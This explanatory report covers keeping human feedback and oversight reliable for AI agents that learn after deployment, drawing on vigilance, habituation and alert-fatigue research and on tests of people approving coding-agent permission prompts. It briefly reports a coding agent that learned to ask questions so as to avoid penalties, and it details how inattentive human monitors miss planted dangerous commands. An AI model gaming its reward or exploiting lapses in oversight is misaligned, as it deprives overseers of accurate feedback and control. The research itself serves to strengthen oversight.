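# Keeping human feedback reliable when AI agents learn over long deployments

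## Learning agents, side effects and the feedback they rely on

A learning agent is an AI system that acts in the world and keeps changing its behaviour in response to feedback after release. Much of that feedback comes from an overseer, an ordinary user or paid reviewer who approves the agent's actions, corrects them or reports harm. The feedback is reliable only while the overseer pays attention. Someone who has approved three hundred similar actions may approve the next one without reading it. Harm then goes unreported, and the agent may treat the missing complaint as permission to continue. Keeping the feedback reliable over months of use depends partly on human psychology and partly on how the system asks for feedback.

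Many agents trained by trial and error do not learn after release. Developers train the agent in simulation, by self-play or from human examples, and then freeze it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this usual practice "train-then-fix". They argue that freezing wastes information wherever the world is too complex to learn in advance and the agent still receives a measurable sign of success. One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began updating its system for matching drivers to riders from the results of each match. They are arguing for continual learning and chose successful cases to support it.

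An agent can learn after release either by having its model retrained or by saving lessons in an external memory, and careless feedback can corrupt it in both cases. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding agent that the software company Cursor retrains on users' responses, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an agent that uses an external memory while its model stays unchanged. After each task, the agent writes down a short rule drawn from the feedback, which it can look up when a similar case arises.

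### How an incomplete objective causes harm

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration of a side effect. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that is the quickest route. Suppose the direct route takes 10 moves, the detour takes 12, and each move lowers the reward by one point. The robot then scores two points more by breaking the vase than by going around it.

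The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but a room also holds electrical sockets, walls and furniture, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every possible disruption beforehand. Any disruption left off the list can become a side effect, which is an unwanted change that the agent causes while doing its task and that its objective does not penalize.

Real products have caused side effects of this kind. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. In South Korea, another vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The paper gives three reasons why such problems surface only after release: designers cannot foresee them all, homes and streets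 differ from test sites, and people differ in what they mind. Better sensors would not be enough, because a robot may detect that it scratched a wall without having any information that scratches are bad. That information often comes from a person.

### How feedback becomes a learned penalty

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes the process in three steps, using the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. First, the agent collects judgements about specific actions in specific situations. Then a statistical model generalises from them. If it has learned that pushing a box over one patch of rug is bad, it predicts a penalty for other patches that nobody has judged. Finally, the agent replans its route to account for the predicted penalty.

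In the version by Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, the agent minimises a weighted sum:

total cost = w₁ × task cost + w₂ × predicted penalty

Their experiments set both weights to 1 and use penalties of 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one. Breaking a vase on a hard floor is severe, and breaking one on carpet is mild. The 10-move route through the vase on the hard floor therefore totals 20 points, so the robot takes the 12-move detour. If the only detour took 16 moves, the robot would still avoid that vase, but it would break one on carpet because that route totals only 15 points. A learned penalty discourages harm without forbidding it, which is why Saisubramanian and Kamar's team restrict their own method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical.

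Because the model generalises from each answer, one correct "no" can prevent many later harms, but one careless "yes" can lead the agent to treat many as acceptable. The model can also generalise only over what the agent records. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the type of floor surface from the box-pushing agent's data, the agent became worse at avoiding damage because it could no longer tell rug from bare floor.

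Both sets of experiments used simulated people, which limits what they can show. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback is "immediate and accurate, when available", and that the chance of getting an answer does not change over time, so their overseer cannot get tired. The box-pushing experiments gave the agent as many as 7,000 queries, though some methods had cut side effects substantially by 500. A person who answered 20 queries a day would need 25 working days to reach 500 and 350 to reach 7,000.

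### The forms of feedback and what they cost

In an invented example, an agent tidies a company's shared files by renaming, moving, merging and deleting them. It takes 400 actions a day, two of them harmful (0.5%), and one employee oversees it. A typical harmful action would be archiving a price list that looks old but that the sales team opens every Monday.

The quickest feedback the employee can give is an approval, which is a yes or no to a single action. But a "no" does not convey how bad the action was, and Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that people may struggle to judge an action in isolation from the rest of the agent's behaviour. An annotated approval adds the severity but requires a second judgement.

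To correct the agent, the employee stops it and supplies a better action, such as moving the price list to the sales folder. Corrections taught the simulated box-pushing agent efficiently, but somebody has to watch the agent work. In a demonstration, the employee tidies a folder personally and the agent compares its own plan with the result. The employee does not have to supervise, but the agent learns nothing about folders missing from the demonstration. People also teach some preferences less consistently than others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry a knife through a kitchen, keeping well away from the stove but only sometimes away from other people.

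In a ranking, the employee says which of two or more actions is better. If both actions in a pair are harmful, choosing the less harmful one may still mark it as acceptable, as it does in Anand and Saisubramanian's scheme. The last form of feedback is the flag, a report that an action was harmful or unwanted, whether or not the system asked for one. To flag the lost price list, the employee must notice that it is gone, connect its absence with the agent, and take the trouble to report it.

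Few studies measure in seconds how long people take to give feedback. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed people judging whether words were positive or negative. A single yes-or-no label took about 4.4 seconds, choosing and labelling one word out of four took 6.5, and ranking four words took 17.3. But the slower answers carried more information. In simulations, a classifier reached 75% accuracy after 1,310 labels, 468 choices or 191 rankings, or roughly 95, 51 and 55 minutes of answering, so single labels took the most time overall despite being the quickest to give. Judging a word is far easier than judging whether a colleague still needs a file, so the office times would all be longer.

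The effort of giving feedback also depends on what the person finds hard to convey. Merker and colleagues argue that asking for more demonstrations puts the burden back on someone who already struggled to show the robot what mattered. They propose that the robot instead ask that person to choose between two options, which they consider a low-effort way to answer.

Richer feedback can be worth the extra effort. Tablan and colleagues tested their memory system on simulated bank customers. Telling the agent only whether it was right or wrong after each task raised its success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and giving it the full correct solution after each failure raised it to 2.6 times. The benchmark supplied both kinds of feedback automatically and without error, so these gains show how much feedback helps when it is reliable.

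### Requests, volunteered feedback and silence

A request is any prompt from the system that asks the overseer for a judgement. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes feedback given in reply to a request from feedback that people volunteer. Replying is faster and takes less attention, because the system has already picked the action to look at and the person doesn't have to notice when feedback is needed. The two kinds of feedback also cover different samples of the system's actions. The system can take into account how it selected the actions it asked about, whereas people tend to volunteer opinions about results they found very good or very bad. For example, if people flag ten file deletions and no renamings, renaming may be safe, or deletions may just be easier to notice.

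Silence is even harder to interpret. If the file agent merges two documents and gets no response, the employee may have checked the merge and found it sound, checked it and missed a fault, or not checked it at all. A considered "yes" rules out the last possibility. Yet some learning rules score all three cases the same. The corrections method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, for example, gives a penalty of zero to any action that the person does not interrupt. The resulting errors are a problem for the learning stage.

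An agent also gets less feedback when it makes no suggestion, an effect that *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes as selective feedback. A system that makes a poor suggestion receives a rejection, but one that stays silent gets no information about whether help was needed. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, offers a simplified reward scheme for Cursor's code-completion tool, Tab. It gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the tool shows nothing, whether or not a suggestion would have helped. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. The tool should therefore show a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%.

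Rewards can also change how often an agent asks questions. Cursor's coding agent once learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. They report that the agent's rate of editing would otherwise have dropped steeply. An agent with the same flaw would send its overseer a growing number of requests that do more to raise its score than to keep anyone safe.

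### Why most requests concern harmless actions

The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions shown to an overseer that the overseer rejects or flags. A false alarm is a request or warning about a harmless action.

Suppose the file-tidying system asks about every action for a five-day week, and the employee answers as follows (again, the counts are invented).

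| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee rejects or flags | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Employee approves | 2 | 1,970 | 1,972 |
| Total | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |

The base rate of harmful actions is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%, and the employee caught 8 of the 10, a catch rate of 80%. The other 1,990 requests were false alarms. The employee rejected only about 1% of these harmless actions, but that still made 20 of the 28 rejections mistaken. An agent that learned from these rejections without further checks would acquire more wrong penalties than right ones.

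Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The employee gave the right answer 98.9% of the time, but a colleague who approved everything without reading it would have a catch rate of zero and still be right 99.5% of the time.

Asking about fewer actions helps, but less than one might expect. Let b be the base rate, h the share of harmful actions that trigger a request and f the share of harmless actions that do. Then:

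share of requests that concern real harm = bh ÷ (bh + (1 − b)f)

A filter that flags 90% of harmful actions and only 10% of harmless ones would send 208 requests in the same week, 9 about harmful actions and 199 false alarms. This cuts the workload by about nine tenths, from 400 requests a day to about 42, but about 96% of requests still interrupt the employee for nothing. For half of them to be worthwhile, the filter could flag no more than 9 of the 1,990 harmless actions. The employee's catch rate also leaves out the one harmful action that the filter misses. If the employee catches 80% of the other nine, about seven of the week's ten harms are stopped.

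### The tasks of running such a scheme

Checking all 400 actions at 30 seconds each would take the employee three hours and twenty minutes a day, so the operator has to ration the employee's attention. The operator first decides which actions need a person and which can go to an automated reviewer, a model or rule that approves or blocks actions in a person's place. The operator then sets a feedback budget, a limit on how many requests the overseer receives in a given period. Within that budget, the system has to choose which actions to ask about and in what form, then group and time the requests so that the overseer can read them properly. The operator must audit the answers, for instance with seeded tests, which are known harmful items placed among real requests to measure the catch rate. The audit should also sample actions that nobody flagged, to find blind spots, which are kinds of side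 effect that keep happening because nobody is asked about them or notices them. Only after these steps can the agent learn from the feedback with the right degree of trust, and that degree will change as the overseer's reliability does.

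## Why attention declines when requests repeat

Overseers may stop reading requests for several different reasons, which are usually grouped together as "fatigue." The employee who oversees the file-tidying agent may miss a harmful action after watching the screen for forty minutes without a break, or because the approval box looks the same as the last three hundred. So many requests may arrive together that nobody could weigh them all. Harm may be so rare that the employee no longer expects any, or past warnings may have been wrong so often that the employee no longer believes them. A short break would help an employee who has watched for too long, but it would do little to restore trust in the warnings.

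Most of the evidence comes from radar operators, doctors and people who see security warnings on their computers. In these settings and in agent oversight, people who stop reading give the answer that takes the least effort, but that answer differs. A doctor dismisses alerts, whereas an overseer will probably approve an agent's requests, because approval lets the work continue.

### Watching for too long

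In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why trained radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed. For two hours, observers watched a line like a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report an occasional double jump. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. Many later experiments confirmed this vigilance decrement, the fall in detection during one unbroken period of watching. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

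Mackworth also found that a telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, as did telling observers how well they were doing. Urging them to concentrate had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research, describes a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

The clock test most resembles the job of an overseer who watches an agent work and has to step in when something goes wrong, because in both cases nothing prompts the observer to respond. Requests break the monotony, but a long queue of them could still bring on the decrement, especially if they arrive quickly. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals when harmless events arrive faster, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same.

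When the catch rate falls, the overseer may have become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or may simply want more evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures the ability to tell them apart, called sensitivity or d′, as

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(share of harmless actions wrongly rejected)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The employee in the earlier example caught 80% of harmful actions and wrongly rejected 1% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.2. Suppose the catch rate drops to 71%. If wrong rejections also drop, from 20 a week to about 9, then d′ has not changed and the employee has only become more reluctant to object. If wrong rejections stay at 20, d′ has fallen to about 2.9. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the detection rate alone cannot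 distinguish these cases.

Researchers still disagree about which change causes the vigilance decrement. Studies in the 1960s and 1970s mostly found growing reluctance to report signals. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell too, by an average of 0.71 on a standardised scale. Thomson and colleagues later objected that observers in many of these tasks make almost no false reports. Because that rate can barely fall further, growing reluctance can look like lost sensitivity.

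To test this, Thomson's team asked people to respond to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, they mixed in the names of other creatures as lures, which produced enough false reports to measure. When the team compared responses to the real targets and the lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the reluctance remained. Klein and Feltmate think that Thomson's team overlooked much of the older literature, and that rejecting lost sensitivity altogether goes too far. Hemmerich and colleagues report that reluctance and brief lapses of attention are the more reliable contributors in the newest analyses. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still consider the cause unexplained after 75 years of work.

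An operator would struggle to tell from ordinary records whether the catch rate falls during a session. With ten harmful actions a week, it would take well over a year to reliably detect a drop from 80% early in the session to 71% late in it. Seeded tests can supply enough cases much faster.

### Expecting nothing to be wrong

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can see them equally well. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. This happened on between 2% and 36% of displays, depending on the condition. When targets were rarer, observers reported a smaller share of them and made fewer false reports. As the session went on, observers became more reluctant to report a target, particularly when targets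 were rare, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change.

One explanation is that people adjust their answers to match how often they have seen targets appear. They expect too many targets at first, then say "yes" less and less often until their rate of "yes" answers is close to the real rate of targets. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation.

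The same adjustment would make sense for an overseer who only wanted to be right as often as possible. If b is the base rate of harm, that overseer should reject an action only when the evidence is at least (1 − b) ÷ b times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. At a base rate of 0.5%, that ratio is 199. With a d′ of 3.2, the employee would then catch only about 46% of harmful actions, compared with 80% before. Wrong rejections would fall from 20 a week to about one, and total mistakes from 22 to between six and seven, but more than twice as many harmful actions would get through.

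An operator who rewards overseers for accuracy therefore encourages them to miss harm. The threshold for rejecting an action should also reflect how serious each mistake is, which means multiplying the ratio of harmless to harmful actions by the seriousness of a wrong rejection and dividing it by the seriousness of a missed harm. If there were 199 harmless actions for every harmful one, and missing a harmful action were 199 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the overseer should reject anything that looked even slightly more like a harmful action than a harmless one.

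The other remedy is to change what the overseer sees, by filtering out safe actions so that harmful ones are more common among the remaining requests. Training may also help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had practised with frequent signals did better later, even when signals had become rare. But the rarest targets in the disk experiment were four times as common as harmful actions are in the file-tidying example, so rarity could affect a real overseer more than it affected the people Baddeley and Colquhoun tested.

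### Seeing the same prompt again

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal as the signal repeats. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it does not require continuous watching and can build up over days from prompts that appear hours apart. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain it in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* as a form of learning. The first time people see a warning, they form a mental model of it. They then unconsciously compare later warnings with that model and pay less attention to any that match. When the warning stops appearing, the model fades and attention partly recovers.

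Brain imaging shows how quickly this decline begins. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a sharp drop in activity in the brain's visual areas the second time people saw a warning. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each in random order. Another 20 screens appeared only once, to check that any decline was not just general tiredness. In most of the brain regions that responded to repetition, activity fell steadily each time an image was repeated. Some regions reacted more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screens, but their response to both faded at a similar rate. Participants only had to say whether each image was familiar from everyday use,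 so the experiment measured attention and not whether they would have heeded the warnings.

Vance's team followed people for longer. In one experiment, they scanned participants and tracked their eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings recovered somewhat overnight but still declined over the week. In a second experiment, participants installed apps on their own phones for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings much less by the end. The decline was smaller among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for example by gaining a symbol, turning red, jiggling or zooming. According to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the BYU Marriott School of Business at the researchers' university, people heeded the changing warnings 20 percent more of the time.

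Some loss of attention is harmless, because people don't need to read the same message carefully every time. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message dropped from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. An agent's approval box is more dangerous because it looks the same each time while the action it describes changes. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people saw a dialog box many times in quick succession before its contents changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

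An operator can respond by sending fewer identical prompts, leaving longer gaps between them and varying their design. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found that warnings that changed kept their advantage over unchanging ones for all five days of an experiment, and the phone study extends this to three weeks. It is unknown whether the advantage would last for the months that a learning agent might be in use. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested warnings about risky chatbot conversations, calls for longer trials because attention may fall once a tool's novelty wears off.

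### Too many requests and too many repeats

If habituation were the main problem, people should respond best to a new reminder soon after it is introduced, and less well over time. If the problem were overload, their response should depend on how much they have to deal with at once. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both predictions in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in a network of health centres in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 326,000 alerts about drug allergies and interactions. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them.

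Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% fall in their likelihood of accepting any one of them. The fall is relative, so if one clinician accepted 20% of reminders, a similar clinician with one more per visit would accept 14%, and one with two more would accept just under 10%. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats was associated with a further 10% fall in acceptance.

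Workload had no detectable effect, as clinicians with more patients or visits accepted reminders at about the same rate as others. The decline with repetition was weaker for drug alerts, perhaps because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for acceptance to fall.

Contrary to a simple account of overload, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, nearly twice as many for each additional alert. The researchers suspect that these clinicians had sicker patients who took many drugs. Unmeasured differences like this can strongly affect comparisons between clinicians, so the 30% figure does not predict what would happen if one clinician's reminders increased.

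The test of habituation used data from just 46 clinicians on six new reminders, the only ones in use long enough to study. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients. The fall probably came late in the season, when many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

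Ancker and colleagues contrast this with a randomised study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. Doctors responded to about 50% of those alerts at first and about 35% after 36 weeks. A vaccination reminder concerns care that the doctor already owes the patient. *Physicians' perceptions of an electronic health record-based clinical trial alert approach* describes a recruitment alert as a way to help a research team find participants, which the doctor is free to ignore. Doctors' willingness to respond may fade sooner when the request is optional.

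The New York clinicians may also have become habituated before the study of new reminders began. They already saw thousands of reminders a year in the same format, so a new one would have looked familiar from the start. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that this exposure could have hidden any further decline. An agent's first request could also get little attention if it goes to someone who already sees many prompts from other software. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* reports a recent hospital trial that relied on recruitment alerts. Doctors who received one also saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts that day, and they enrolled 23 of the 145 eligible patients.

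### Learning that warnings are usually wrong

People also stop responding because they have learned that a warning rarely matters. Ancker and colleagues relate this to matching behaviour, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as they expect it to be right. The same behaviour makes observers say "yes" less often when targets are rare. The New York records fit this idea. Clinicians dismissed 88% of a reminder's later repeats for the same patient if they had dismissed it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it.

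Those figures cannot show whether the clinicians had lost trust or had good reason to dismiss the reminder both times. Drug-allergy alerts show more clearly how distrust might develop, because their faults are well known. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, reviewed 69 articles and found that doctors override up to 90% of these alerts. Many alerts concern a whole class of drugs when the patient reacted to only one, or rely on allergy lists that are out of date or record side effects as allergies. Doctors are more likely to accept an alert if it names the exact drug on the patient's allergy list and if they do not see it often.

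Removing bad alerts seems to help a little. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before it withdrew the irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards. Part of that drop comes from removing alerts that everyone ignores, which lowers the average override rate even if nobody reads the remaining alerts more carefully. With the filter from the file-tidying example, 96% of requests would still be false alarms, which would do little to build trust.

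Légat and colleagues note that doctors who tire of one type of alert may also respond less to other types. An agent that asks about every file it renames could therefore make its overseer less attentive to a rare request to delete something.

### What acceptance rates leave out

Few of these studies checked whether people gave the right answer. Doctors may accept a reminder that is unnecessary or dismiss one that is wrong for that patient. Ancker and colleagues could not judge more than a million alerts one by one, and they note that many overrides are appropriate because the doctor has information that the computer doesn't. A falling acceptance rate is therefore weaker evidence of harm than a falling catch rate would be.

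The number of alerts can also distort the response rate. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system that sent an average of 1.12 alerts per patient before a redesign and 4.92 afterwards. Staff followed the link in the alert 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so the response per alert fell from about 60% to about 14%. This may also explain some of the decline that Ancker and colleagues found with repeated reminders, since a clinician who has already dealt with a problem has no reason to accept another reminder about it.

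Older figures on allergy alerts show how override rates can mislead. According to a study that Légat and colleagues cite, doctors overrode 72 of 105 alerts (69%) in 2001 and 341 of 420 (81%) in 2006. Although the override rate rose, the number of alerts they accepted also rose, from 33 to 79.

The largest long-term record, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020), has a similar weakness. It followed 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul through 18 months and 2.7 million drug alerts. The alerts appeared as a line of text under the prescription and did not block the doctor's work. Doctors overrode 62% of them, which is low for such systems. The override rate began to climb after about a year and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. It climbed most among doctors who received the most alerts. But the number of alerts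 rose at about the same time, so either overload or habituation could explain the change, and nobody assessed whether the additional overrides were mistakes.

A rising approval rate does not prove that an agent's overseer has become careless, because the agent may have learned to take fewer harmful actions. Only testing whether the overseer rejects actions known to be harmful can distinguish the two explanations.

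### Whether making decisions is tiring in itself

Another theory is that each decision uses up mental energy, whatever it is about. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) defines decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less effort. Several well-known results seem to support this theory. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* summarises a study in which Israeli parole boards were more lenient early in the day and again after lunch, and others in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics or opioids as the day went on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, who were less accurate on days when they issued many.

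These studies mostly looked for patterns in existing records, and cases later in the day may differ from earlier ones. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test, using data on 231,076 calls and 174 nurses from a Swedish medical advice line. A journal accepted the researchers' plan before they had access to the data. The nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care on a five-point scale. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would choose higher, safer ratings and would more often fall back on the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint.

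The main comparison used the early afternoon, when nurses from two shifts took calls from the same pool in nearly random order. Morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and afternoon nurses for just over half an hour, but their ratings were almost the same. The morning nurses rated calls 0.05 standard deviations more urgent, with a plausible range from zero to 0.10, and had 7% higher odds of choosing their usual rating. A second comparison, of calls just before and after a break, found small differences in the opposite direction from the prediction.

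Andersson and colleagues report that their data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. That ratio probably overstates the evidence against an effect, because it depends on which effects the analysis treated as possible beforehand. Their analysis allowed for shifts of 10 points or more on a scale that runs only from 0 to 4, and compared with shifts that large, any small effect looks like no effect. The ranges of plausible effect sizes are a better guide, and they rule out an effect as large as the 0.2 standard deviations the researchers set out to detect.

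The same records show how easily the earlier studies could have mistaken a change in callers for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to about 15% of calls at eight in the morning and 21% at midnight, but different people call at night, and other clinics are closed.

The advice line differs from an agent's approval queue in ways that limit the comparison. A nurse took about 21 calls in a shift, spoke to a new person each time and gave the highest rating to 16% of calls. An overseer might answer hundreds of nearly identical requests, almost none of which matter. The study also measured how ratings changed, not whether they were correct. It is good evidence against the idea that judgement in general wears out within a working day, and it agrees with Ancker and colleagues' finding that the amount of work made no difference. It has little bearing on habituation or distrust, because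 the nurses' work gave them few reasons to stop listening.

### Whether ignoring requests is rational

Someone who ignores mostly useless requests may be making good use of their time. In the file-tidying example, with a base rate of 0.5% and a catch rate of 80%, the employee has to read 250 requests to catch one harmful action. At 30 seconds each, that takes just over two hours. If the typical harm is a misplaced price list that takes ten minutes to find, reading every request wastes time. The filter from the earlier example reduces the reading to about 14 minutes per harm caught, which is close to the ten minutes saved.

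Economists have a formal version of this argument called rational inattention. Andersson and colleagues used it to make their predictions. The theory treats attention as a cost that people weigh against the value of a better decision. When attention becomes more costly, people gather less information and rely more on what they already believe. For a choice between approving and rejecting, the theory gives

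chance of rejecting = r × e^(v/λ) ÷ (r × e^(v/λ) + 1 − r)

Here r is the share of actions that the person rejects, v is how much better rejecting this particular action would be than approving it, and λ is how much effort attention takes. The employee's results in the invented week fit the formula if a missed harm is about 17 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If attention then took twice as much effort, the best value of r would be zero, and the employee should approve everything without reading it. Under this theory, a moderate increase in effort, for example from longer requests or a slower screen, could therefore make a rational overseer stop reading altogether.

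Some medical evidence supports the argument. Légat and colleagues found only one study that followed patients after doctors overrode allergy alerts, and harm was infrequent in that study. Doctors' most common reasons for overriding the alerts are also sensible, such as the patient having taken the drug before without trouble.

But much of the inattention seems to be automatic. Someone who skipped requests only because they were low in value would start reading again when the stakes rose. In one study that Vance and colleagues review, people remembered how they had answered earlier security warnings and gave the same answers to new ones, even when the risk was different. People also heeded warnings more when they had a red background or jiggled. These changes should matter little to someone who has calculated that a warning is not worth reading, because neither gives any information about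 the risk.

Even a careful calculation can go wrong if the overseer lacks the right information. An employee who stops reading requests also stops finding harmful ones, and so never tests the belief that harm is rare. The employee may also have less at stake than others do, since approving a request unread can save the employee 30 seconds but lose the sales team its price list. And because a learning agent generalises from each answer, a request deserves more attention than its single action would justify. An overseer who knows only about that action will tend to read too little.

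It is therefore sometimes reasonable for an overseer to ignore requests, even though this harms the feedback scheme. Sending fewer and better requests gives overseers more reason to pay attention, as does showing them what their past answers led to, but telling them to be more careful does not.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can act at once, and an operator can rarely isolate one by observing ordinary use. Records of when requests arrived, how long each answer took and how overseers did on seeded tests can still help the operator choose which remedy to try first.

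| Cause | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | The catch rate falls within one session and recovers after a break | Add short breaks and tell overseers promptly how they did |
| Rarity of harm | Overseers reject fewer harmful actions and fewer harmless ones | Filter out safe actions, and stop rewarding overall accuracy |
| Habituation | Answers to identical prompts get faster over days, then slow down after a gap or a change of design | Send fewer identical prompts and vary their appearance |
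| Overload | The catch rate falls when many requests arrive together, at any time of day | Remove repeats and limit how many requests arrive at once |
| Learned distrust | Overseers dismiss one type of warning whatever it looks like | Fix or withdraw the types that are most often wrong |
| Decision fatigue | Answers get worse with hours worked, even on new and varied cases | Compare rested and tired overseers on the same cases before changing their shifts |
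| Rational inattention | Overseers read requests about costly actions and skip the rest | Make requests quicker to judge and show what past answers led to |

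## How well people supervise AI agents over a session and over months

Researchers have only recently begun to test how well people supervise AI agents, and most of the participants are software developers, whose field uses agents most. Within a single session, these participants missed most of the dangerous commands and hidden defects that researchers planted. Over months, people approve more of their agents' actions and many say they have become less careful, but none of the long-term studies measured whether they also let more harm through.

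### One dangerous command among many prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how carefully people answer these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

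At that catch rate, the employee who oversees the file-tidying agent would stop one or two of the week's ten harmful actions instead of eight. The agent would receive approval for the other eight or nine and could learn from each approval.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The file-tidying agent takes 400 actions over an eight-hour day, so it would send its fiftieth prompt after an hour.

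This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have made up more of the group that saw the command late. Suppose careful testers block 25% of dangerous commands throughout and hasty ones block 2%. If careful testers were 65% of the early group and 13% of the late group, the rates would be 17% and 5% without anyone's attention changing. The two groups would have to differ a great deal to explain the whole drop, so some of it is probably habituation. Testing each person several times, or randomizing when each saw the command, would have given a clearer answer.

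The overall rate of 13.6% may also understate how well people review in ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people review badly, because it published the result to support making automated review the default for most subscribers.

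Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and suggests that many users approve them by reflex. That figure is weaker evidence than the experiment, because even a careful user would approve nearly everything if nearly all the requests were harmless.

People can supervise agents much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these.

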